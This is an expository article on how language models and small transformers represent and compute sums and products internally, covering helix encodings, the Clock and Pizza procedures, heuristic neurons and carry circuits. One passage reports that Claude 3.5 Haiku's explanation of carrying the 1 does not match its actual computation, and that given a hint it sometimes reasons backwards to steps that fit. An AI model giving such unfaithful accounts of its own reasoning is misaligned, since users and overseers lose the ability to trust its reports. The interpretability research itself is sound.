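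### A true value in several pieces

With a code like this, a model might hold 95 as three separate pieces: "about 90" on the line, "ends in 5" on the period-10 circle and "near the end of the hundred" on the period-100 circle. These pieces may first come together in the logits. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that long waves in the logits favour numbers of roughly the right size, while short waves favour numbers with the right remainder.

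The numbers 85 and 95 have the same angles at periods 2, 5 and 10. They differ only on the line and on the period-100 circle, which encode size. On that circle, 85 is at 306° and 95 is at 342°. If a model answers 85 to 36+59, only a probe of the line or the period-100 circle could show whether it had represented 95, because both numbers are odd and end in 5.

Sometimes a model does seem to hold the whole value. Llama 3.1 8B tends to name the wrong month when asked which one comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sums from such failed prompts into addition prompts, the model stated the correct sum (30 in this example, since October is month 10) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

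A single activation can hold both a true value and a false one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and trained probes on its activations at individual digits of the answer. From a single activation, they could read the column sum, the incoming carry, the correct digit and the digit the model stated, even though the last two sometimes differed.

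## How a sum is built by rotation

A model that represents 36 and 59 as positions on circles can add them by rotating the first position by the angle of the second, just as the hour hand of a clock moves three hours on from 10 to reach 1. Researchers first found this procedure in tiny networks that only did addition. They later found strong signs of it in language models, where some layers seem to build the sum and later layers turn it into a stated number.

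### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 60+70 gives 17 instead of 130. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and had no other task, which made it simple enough for the researchers to recover its procedure from the weights.

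The network places each number on several circles and adds the angles. Its activations contain only the cosines and sines of those angles, so it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The same identities would give the last digit of 36+59 on a period-10 circle. There, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are −0.59.

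cos(x + y) = (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1

sin(x + y) = (−0.59)(0.81) + (−0.81)(−0.59) = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, the position of 5. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 216° + 324° = 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The full turn corresponds to the carried ten, which the period-10 circle does not record.

The network still has to turn this position into an answer. It does so by comparing the position with that of every candidate c. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, a circle contributes this much to the candidate's logit, up to a constant factor:

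cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high. On one of the network's circles, each step of one covers 14/113 of a full turn, so eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn and end almost where they began. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 there. On another circle, each step covers 35/113 of a turn, so the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five circles. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4. Other networks of this kind use between three and eight circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

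The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else from the logits cut its loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70%.

During training, the network first memorised its training pairs, in about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it developed the rotation mechanism, but its answers to new pairs remained mostly wrong. They improved suddenly only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss began to fall well before the network's answers improved. So a network can have at least part of a working adding mechanism while giving wrong answers, apparently because memorised material outweighs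 it. These results are averages over many pairs, so we can't tell from them how well the mechanism had computed any particular sum.

### The pizza

The identities require the network to multiply the coordinates of one operand by those of the other. Attention can supply these products because it multiplies what it copies by weights that depend on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 with the attention weights held constant, so that attention could not supply the products. The networks still learned to add, using a different procedure that Zhong and colleagues named Pizza, in contrast to Clock, the procedure that multiplies.

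A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On the period-10 circle, the midpoint between 36 and 59 is (0, −0.59), which lies in the direction of 270°. That is half of 540°, so doubling the angle leads to 180° and the digit 5. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

At t = 270°, the left side is 0 − 1 = −1, which is also the cosine of 540°.

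This method works less well when the operands are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre. For 36+51, the last digits 6 and 1 are exactly opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The same is true of 37+52, so the two sums have identical midpoints on this circle even though the first ends in 7 and the second in 9.

Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the operands. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

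A Pizza network can give a wrong answer because its signal for the sum is too weak to read, even if it never computed a definite wrong value. Its errors should depend on the difference between the operands, which doesn't affect the strength of the signal in a Clock network.

By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. So a procedure found in one small network may not appear in another trained on the same sums, let alone in a language model.

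### The route through a language model

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) made the first map of how language models do arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave models questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and replaced the output of one attention layer or one MLP at a time with its output on a question with different operands. In GPT-J, replacements had large effects in three places: the first MLP at the operand tokens, attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last token around layer 20.

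This suggested that attention carries the operands to the last token, where the late MLPs produce the result. But patching a part that only passes on the operands would also change the output. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Patching a part that carries the operands should still affect the output, because the operands differ, while patching a part that carries the result should have little effect, because both results are 32.

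The late MLPs seemed to carry the result. In GPT-J, their share of the total effect of all MLPs fell from 40.2% to 4.4% when the answers matched, while the attention layers' influence stayed roughly the same. The pattern was similar in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. It also seems specific to calculation. The late MLPs' share in GPT-J was 8.7% when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% for questions about facts such as capital cities.

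Because 25+7 and 14+18 share a last digit and a rough size as well as a sum, an MLP that produced only "ends in 2" would pass the test as a carrier of the result. Stolfo and colleagues located where information about the result enters the residual stream, but that information may not be the whole sum.

They also studied Pythia 2.8B on problems with three operands. Pretrained models did very poorly on these, and GPT-J got fewer than 10% right. Before extra training, the only MLP with a notable effect at the last token was in the last layer. After training raised accuracy to about 40%, the familiar group of middle and late MLPs also had an effect. A model that can't do a type of problem may therefore lack the stage that produces the result, in which case it would not hold the right number when it states a wrong one.

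### The helix of the sum

Stolfo and colleagues did not determine how a model represents the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the result is another helix, and that language models build it with the Clock procedure. They had GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B answer all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 without writing out any steps. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

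Kantamneni and Tegmark first had to show that the models use the helix when they add. If GPT-J is computing 12+59, replacing its activation for 12 with the one for 36 should raise the logit of 95. They made replacements of this kind, but patched in a reconstruction from the helix's nine numbers instead of the real activation. If the helix leaves out something the model needs, the reconstruction should work less well than the real activation.

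They compared it with other simplified versions of the activation. One came from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Another used powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on).

| What replaced the operand's activation in GPT-J | Largest average rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
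| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| PCA | 6.13 |
| Powers of the number | 3.09 |

The helix did better than PCA even though PCA was free to choose its directions from the data. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result doesn't come just from having nine adjustable terms. The small gap between the helix and the circles alone suggests that GPT-J relies mainly on the circles when it adds. This may be because adding along a line is less accurate. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted an almost perfectly straight line to the number codes and tried to add along it, they got the right sum less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, while GPT-J managed more than 80%.

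At the equals sign, the activation fitted a helix for the sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested by patching. For 36+59, each part of this helix follows from the corresponding parts of the operands:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Their sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | size |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
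| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | divisible by 5 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

The carry does not require a separate step. On the period-100 circle, the units digits 6 and 9 add 15 steps of 3.6°, which moves the position past the eighties into the nineties.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined which parts of GPT-J perform this computation. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the operands' helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum. MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits, with help from a few late attention heads.

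Two kinds of evidence support the division at layer 19. One concerns the outputs of the MLPs. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for the sum describes these outputs better and better, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the helix fits less well and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. The other concerns what individual neurons respond to. Important neurons in the earlier group respond mainly to the operands, while those in the later group respond mainly to the sum. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right when Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed all the others at their averages. (Other researchers interpret such neurons as a collection of rules of thumb rather than as parts of one procedure.)

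To reduce noise, Kantamneni and Tegmark limited all of these patching experiments to sums that the models got right. The two stages therefore describe GPT-J when it adds correctly. The experiments don't show whether the helix is correct, blurred or misplaced when the model gets a sum wrong.

### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark know what goes into MLPs 14 to 18 and what comes out during the build stage, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities.

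This weakens the case for the Clock in particular. A Pizza network also ends up with a point at the angle of the sum, although the point is fainter for some pairs of operands. Either procedure would therefore produce a helix for the sum, so finding one doesn't reveal which the model used. The difference may not matter much for whether the model had the sum, but it matters for explaining errors, because only the Pizza predicts that the sum will be hard to read for certain pairs of operands.

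In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is because Llama's MLPs are more elaborate. Each neuron in these gated MLPs computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results. This lets it form a product in one step, whereas GPT-J's simpler neurons have to approximate one.

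Feucht and colleagues later identified 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of its neurons, that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced Llama's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each working on circles of one period. Within a group, each neuron pushes the activation in a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the operands, and together these pushes point to the position of the sum.

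When Llama worked out a month, a weekday or an hour, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading for the starting point and the other for the number of steps to add. This resembles the identities, where each term multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other. But in plain sums such as 36+59, both readings of every neuron responded to both operands. Llama has the means to multiply, but nobody has yet shown that its neurons carry out the identities term by term.

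The size of an error might depend on which group of neurons fails. Two of the neurons handle only whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off these two on questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. A fault in that group should therefore tend to cause errors of one, while a fault in the groups with the longest periods could cause errors of ten or more but leave the last digit correct.

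### What GPT-J gets wrong

GPT-J's actual errors are mostly of this larger kind. It failed on 19.5% of the sums, and in more than half of those cases it stated a wrong number. In 45.7% of these numerical errors the answer was too low by exactly 10, as 85 would be for 36+59, and in another 27.9% it was too high by exactly 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations. The model might fail to carry when it builds the helix of the sum, or it might build the helix correctly and then read it out incorrectly. If it failed to carry, answers that are too low by 10 should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as 6 and 9 do. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference, so they rejected the first explanation and examined the read-out.

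The model's logits tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the right answer is 95, the tokens 85 and 105 also have high logits. The logits also slope downwards on average, which favours smaller numbers. These two patterns would plausibly explain why errors of 10 are so common and why more of them are too low than too high.

The helix could still have been wrong. The carry test rules out one fault in the build stage, forgetting to carry, and a mechanism that adds by rotation has no separate carry to forget. The build stage could fail in other ways that don't involve the last digits. It might put the sum at 306° on the period-100 circle, the position of 85, instead of at 342°. Or it might leave that circle too faint to determine the tens digit. In both cases the short circles would still favour every number ending in 5, and the logits would show the same ripple.

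Kantamneni and Tegmark did not check the helix of the sum on the prompts that GPT-J got wrong, so their analysis explains the size of the errors better than the cause. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the helix is correct and later layers decode it incorrectly, but they have not shown that GPT-J represented 95 internally when it output 85.

### Room for a true value

The hypothesis is possible only because the model builds the sum and reads it out in separate stages. If different pathways for the last digit and the approximate size fed directly into the logits, the model might not represent 95 at any earlier point.

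When GPT-J adds correctly, it seems to represent the whole sum before it selects an answer. The activation after layer 18 contains a helix for the sum, and most of the conversion into logits happens in later layers. MLPs 14 to 18 take the operands as input and output the sum, which is good evidence for the fourth of the five grades, that the model's own mechanism produced the value. Neurons in later layers respond to that sum, which is evidence for the fifth grade, that the model uses the value.

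When GPT-J answers 85 instead of the correct 95, whether it held 95 depends on the state of the helix at the end of the build stage. A correct helix might remain until the last layer alongside the wrong answer, unless a later layer cancels it.

The stages overlap. Some of the MLPs that build the helix also affect the logits directly, and a few attention heads in layers 15 to 18 process both the operands and the sum. A researcher who finds 95 at layer 16 and 85 at layer 20 would still have to establish whether the 95 was a finished sum or an intermediate result.

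Direct evidence from questions about months shows that a model can complete the first stage and fail in the second. Llama 3.1 8B answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, as in August plus three, which gives 11, or November. When the total was higher and the model had to subtract 12 or 24, its accuracy fell to 55%. The addition is much the same in both cases, which suggests that the errors come from the conversion. This also fits the patching result of Feucht and colleagues, who recovered the correct total in 63% of the failed questions.

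Llama may not have added wrongly in the remaining 37% of cases. Across all month questions, the same patch recovered the total only a little over 60% of the time, even with answers exactly 100 too high counted as successes, so many of the failures may come from the patch. The result shows that a correct total can precede a wrong answer when the model has to do something further with that total. It can't be extended to GPT-J's errors of 10, because ordinary addition has no step that turns 30 into a month.

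## Separate pathways for size, last digit and carry

When GPT-J adds correctly, its activations seem to contain the whole sum several layers before it outputs a token. A model could instead compute the sum's size and last digit in separate pathways that combine only in the logits or shortly before them. Researchers have found arrangements like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and several open models, and a cleaner version in small networks that only do arithmetic.

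### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the features active at the equals sign. On their charts of all 10,000 sums, a feature that responds to sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to the operands' last digits appears as a regular grid. With the labels that Lindsey and colleagues use, the two main paths look like this:

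| Step | Size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an operand | a number near 57 | a number ending in 9 |
| Lookup | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The labels are approximate. A feature for numbers near 57 also responds to 59, and the size path gives about 92 instead of 95. A third path has medium precision. Late in the network, the three paths together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, which raises the logit of the token 95. Some of the earlier features also directly raise the logits of matching numbers.

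When the model adds 36 and 59, neither path carries a one. The last-digit path keeps only the 5 from 6+9=15. The size path adds something near 36 to something near 60, which puts the total in the nineties without a carry.

The lookup step exists for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If the inputs come separately from each operand, the total for a and b has the form u(a) + v(b), and therefore

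[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because these two pairs of sums use the same four contributions. The feature therefore can't single out sums of 5. Haiku avoids this problem by first using features that detect combinations such as 6 with 9, which then feed into features for the result.

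Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths in the real model by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing either operand's last-digit features suppressed the whole last-digit path but left "the sum is near 92" mostly intact, which explains why Haiku's wrong answers in those tests, 98 and 91, stayed in the nineties. Reversing the operands' size features suppressed the size path but not the last digit. When the researchers reversed the lookup for 6 and 9, Haiku spread its probability over a range of about five numbers. An experimenter can therefore disrupt one path while the other keeps working, and the same could presumably happen when the model makes an ordinary mistake.

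On this prompt Haiku comes close to representing the whole sum, because 95 and 195 are the only possible results that end in 95. But Ameisen and colleagues report that almost no features represent the full answer until the very last layers, which leaves Haiku much less room than GPT-J to compute a correct total and then change it to a wrong one.

### The same lookup in other texts

The lookup for 6 and 9 is also active outside addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where an interval had begun at minute 6 and earlier intervals had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It was also active in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a reader can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Haiku's graph for that reference contained five features also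 found in plain sums, as well as features for when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the lookup for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Open models show a similar pattern on a coarser scale. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits in five models and found that calculations in digits and in number words used very similar circuits. When a model only had to write an expression such as 2*1+3 in words, it used a different circuit, although the input was the same.

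Haiku can also use the result of a lookup without stating it, at least for a sum as small as 4+5. Given (4+5)*3, it answers 27. The features for 4+5 push towards the answer 9 by default, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 9 also feeds into the next step.

Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 doesn't match its graph for 36+59. Lindsey and colleagues also computed the graph for 95 within the conversation that contained this explanation and found the same features as before, so the longer prompt had not made Haiku switch to the school method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but have to develop their own ways of doing it internally. If Haiku answered 85 and explained that it had forgotten to carry, the explanation would be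 no better as evidence. (Given a hint about the answer to a harder problem, it sometimes works backwards to steps that fit.)

### Filtering out size or remainder

Haiku's graph mainly covers one sum. Zhou and colleagues separated size from last digit across a whole test set in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of new sums right, then examined how each layer contributed to the logits.

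For 15+93, one late MLP raised the logits of all even numbers, while many others mainly favoured numbers near 108. Neither kind of contribution can identify 108 by itself. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is still at 0.99993 of its maximum at 107, so it hardly distinguishes the two. A wave of period 2 separates them, with a value of −1 at 107, but it is as high at 106 and 8 as at 108.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered out chosen waves by making the smallest change to the output of each attention layer or MLP that stopped it from contributing those waves to the logits. They counted periods of up to about 10 as short and all others as long.

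| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (size) | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves from the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 and 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves from attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The size estimate therefore comes mostly from the MLPs. Attention provides information about remainders, but the MLPs evidently provide some too, because removing short waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

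When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on only these sums, it showed no peaks at the short periods. It got 94.4% right, and its wrong answers were often off by one, as one would expect from a size estimate with no separate last digit to correct it.

The errors of ordinary pretrained models look more like they come from a fault in the size path. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect the internals of those last two models, so the pattern of errors is the only evidence that they have such a fault.

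### A circuit for each column

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn a method closer to the one taught in school, with a separate calculation for each column. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. Each digit was its own token, and the model wrote the answer from left to right.

To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, the network's three attention heads read three neighbouring columns. One head supplies the last digit of the current column's sum. Another determines whether the next column to the right produces a carry, sums to exactly 9, or does neither. The third determines whether the column beyond that produces a carry. The MLP then maps the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations to digits. Quirke and Barez suggest that it memorises all 60, but they did not test this.

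Ablations support the division among the heads. On questions without carries, removing the head for the current column raised the model's loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The model reached 99% accuracy, but it uses only the two columns to the right of the current one, so it fails when a carry has to travel further.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, on data with extra examples of long carries. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Their proposed mechanism marks each column with one of three values: 1 if the column sum is at least 10, 0 if it is at most 8, and U, for uncertain, if it is 9. In the last case the column produces a carry only if it receives one. To combine a column's mark X with the mark Y from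 its right, the network applies the rule

combine(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

In 555+448, the units sum to 13 and get the mark 1, while the tens and hundreds each sum to 9 and get the mark U. Combining the marks gives combine(combine(U, U), 1) = 1, so the hundreds column produces a carry and the answer, 1,003, begins with 1.

Quirke and colleagues found the components for these steps in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In causal tests on four networks, switching only the carry that decided an answer digit changed exactly that digit. In a five-digit network, keeping 48 of the 152 components and averaging out the rest preserved 94% of the accuracy, whereas keeping 48 random ones preserved none. No single component was necessary, because several delivered the same carry. A researcher who removed one of them and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the network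 had no carry there.

To answer 36+59, a network of this kind would never need to assemble 95 as a whole. It adds the carry from the units to the 8 from the tens column, writes 9, and produces the 5 in a later pass. If the carry didn't reach the tens column, the network would write 85, even though the 8, the 5 and the carry could all be present and correct.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that it does, and their networks have only about 10 million parameters. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division in small networks, where the first layer adds the digits and the second handles carries. The paper also reports suggestive evidence of this division in three language models with 7 billion parameters, but Haiku's graph for 36+59 looks quite different.

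### A bag of heuristics

The column circuits amount to an algorithm, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models don't have one. The study tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on short problems with the four basic operations. On this account, the answer comes from a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of the numbers that fit it.

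A neuron's contribution is easy to write down. When neuron n is active with strength aₙ, it adds aₙ times a fixed list of numbers vₙ to the residual stream. If uₜ is the list by which the output matrix scores token t, then, leaving out rescaling and effects through later layers, the neurons together change that token's logit by

Σ aₙ (vₙ · uₜ)

In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It helps with 226−68=158 but can't distinguish 158 from 159. Other neurons respond to a single operand and mostly supply information to later layers.

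Here is how four such neurons might handle 36+59, with each adding 1 to the numbers that fit. (The neurons and scores are invented.)

| Pattern | 85 | 93 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 80 and 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result is odd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The token 95 gets the highest score although no neuron stands for 95. If the neuron for 90 to 110 stays inactive, 85 and 95 tie with a score of 3, and a slight general preference for smaller numbers, like the one in GPT-J's logits, is enough to make the model output 85.

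Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of Llama 3 8B's later layers, or 1.5%, were enough for most of its arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern from a list they had compiled by inspection. Switching off all the neurons that matched one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons chosen by all the patterns that a given problem fitted lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons. These results are good causal evidence that the patterns matter. The 91% is less impressive, because the researchers chose the patterns themselves and counted any overlap above 60% as a match.

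They also tried to explain wrong answers by comparing 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more associated neurons on average, so the errors weren't explained by too few heuristics fitting those problems. They also tested whether the neurons gave the correct number too little support, either by being less active than they should have been or by raising its logit too weakly. The correct number did receive slightly less support on the failed problems, but this small difference doesn't explain why the model gives a particular wrong number, or why that number so often differs from the right one by exactly 10.

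Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems, and looked for cases where a model succeeded in one format and failed in another. They then copied the activations of neurons important in all three formats from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, copying the activations of about 50 of these neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying those of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

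The failures therefore don't seem to come from a separate, worse circuit for one of the formats. But the experiment doesn't show that the model had the right sum when it failed, because the copied neurons write the answer and may have brought it over from the successful run. Success in another format shows that the model can add the two numbers, but not that it added them on the prompt where it failed.

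Naganna and colleagues also labelled the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B by what they respond to on plain sums. They assigned 808 labels for a digit pattern in the result, 596 for a remainder and 387 for a range, and some neurons got several labels. Only 22 labels were for one particular result, so most of these neurons respond to parts of an answer.

In the same model, a linear probe trained on correctly solved problems could nevertheless read the whole answer, getting more than half right from layer 19 and 92% at layer 29. This is consistent with the heuristics account, because a linear probe, like the output matrix, computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates for each possible answer. It can therefore combine "about 90" with "ends in 5" and output 95 at a layer where no component of the model has yet combined them to choose an answer.

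### Heuristics or rotation

The rotation account and the heuristics account both cover GPT-J, so their differences can't come simply from studying different models. To some extent they describe the same neurons in different terms. For example, a wave of period 10 could reach its maximum of 1 at numbers ending in 5, and a neuron could become active when the wave exceeds 0.9. The wave reaches only 0.81 at numbers ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron responds only to numbers ending in 5, and an observer could call it a heuristic. A neuron that applies a threshold to a longer wave could similarly respond to a range of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as compatible with the rotation account, and note that some respond to operands much as the neurons in that account do.

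Waves don't seem to explain every feature, however. Haiku also has features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95. The numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999 and so on) don't recur at a fixed interval, so no single wave can pick them out. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that models use Fourier features, but think they are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

The two accounts differ on whether later layers read a finished sum, which matters for explaining a wrong answer. The rotation account has better evidence that GPT-J builds such a sum, since patching in a helix for the sum changes the output. The heuristics account describes more directly how the model produces its logits. They could both be right, about successive stages of the computation. The argument that explains Haiku's lookups also implies that a single simple neuron can't pick out sums ending in 5 from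 separate operands, so earlier layers must already have combined the operands somehow. The labels on the late neurons don't show whether those layers built a complete helix or only a collection of smaller lookups.

The main circuit experiments behind both accounts used problems that the models solved correctly, so neither account explains much about what happens inside a model when it gets an answer wrong.

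### When the parts give 85

Suppose that on 36+59 a model's size path gives about 84 instead of 92, while its last-digit path works normally. Numbers ending in 5 lie ten apart, and the one closest to 84 is 85, so the model states 85. To state 95, it would need a size estimate between 90 and 100. Haiku's label "near 92" is too loose to give an exact margin, but taken literally, it would mean that an estimate slightly more than two too low produces a wrong answer.

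In this case the network gets the last digit right and the size wrong. The final step combines them properly, since 85 is the best answer given those two results. The network still holds the operands, which determine 95, but it never computes 95 from them. No later step therefore replaces a correct total, unlike in the broken calculator, where the faulty display does.

In the column circuit that loses its carry, the 8, the 5 and the carry can all be correct, and together they determine 95, even though the network failed to combine them. Here the two parts together indicate 85, so a researcher who recovered both perfectly would still get the wrong answer.

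The filtering experiments show that deliberately causing a fault in the size path can produce such errors. It is harder to establish whether such a fault also causes the errors that occur without intervention. An answer that is too low by 10 fits a bad size estimate, but it fits equally well with a correct helix that later layers decode incorrectly. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to measure the size signal on the failed prompt, before the output, and check whether it was near 84 or near 95.

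Some findings would not show that the model held 95, even if they seemed to. The last-digit path raises the logit of 95 together with those of 75, 85 and 105, so 95 could have the second-highest logit without any component having computed it. If an experimenter strengthened the features for sums near 92 and the answer changed to 95, the experimenter would have supplied the missing information about the sum's size.

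## How transformers multiply, and what is missing when they fail

When a model adds two numbers, each column has two digits and a carry of at most 1. Multiplication can put several digit products in a column, and with four-digit numbers the carry can exceed 30. A model therefore needs intermediate totals for multiplication that it doesn't need for addition, and researchers can check whether a model that fails to multiply correctly has them.

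### Why products are harder than sums

Worked column by column from the right, 34 × 27 looks like this:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×7 = 28 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Tens | 3×7 + 4×2 = 21 + 8 = 29 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 3×2 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The result is 918. To write the general rule, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ in one operand and bⱼ in the other. The column sum sₖ adds up the digit products that belong in column k. The running total tₖ also includes the carry from the column to the right:

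sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

The last digit of tₖ is the digit of the answer, and the rest of tₖ is the next carry, rₖ. In the tens column above, 31 gives the digit 1 and the carry 3.

A model that has the running total for a column needs nothing else from that column or the ones to its right. Getting the total is the hard part because it can depend on many digit products. The tens digit of 34 × 27 depends on three of the four digit products, and the thousands digit of a product of two four-digit numbers depends on ten of the sixteen. A small error in a total can be hard to spot in the answer. If the tens total comes out as 30 instead of 31, the answer is 908 instead of 918. If the model leaves out 4 × 2, the answer is 838.

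The work also grows faster with length in multiplication than in addition. Carries in a sum grow in proportion to the number of digits, while partial products grow with its square (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). In that paper's tests, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, frontier models got more than half of the products correct up to eight digits, and every model failed at fifteen.

### One model with the running total and one without

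In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. Both had two layers with four attention heads each and learned from the same 80,800 problems, with the digits written units first. One model trained only on operands and answers. The other started with examples that also included the written steps, such as 48 + 360 and the running sum 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of those steps, until only the operands and the answer remained.

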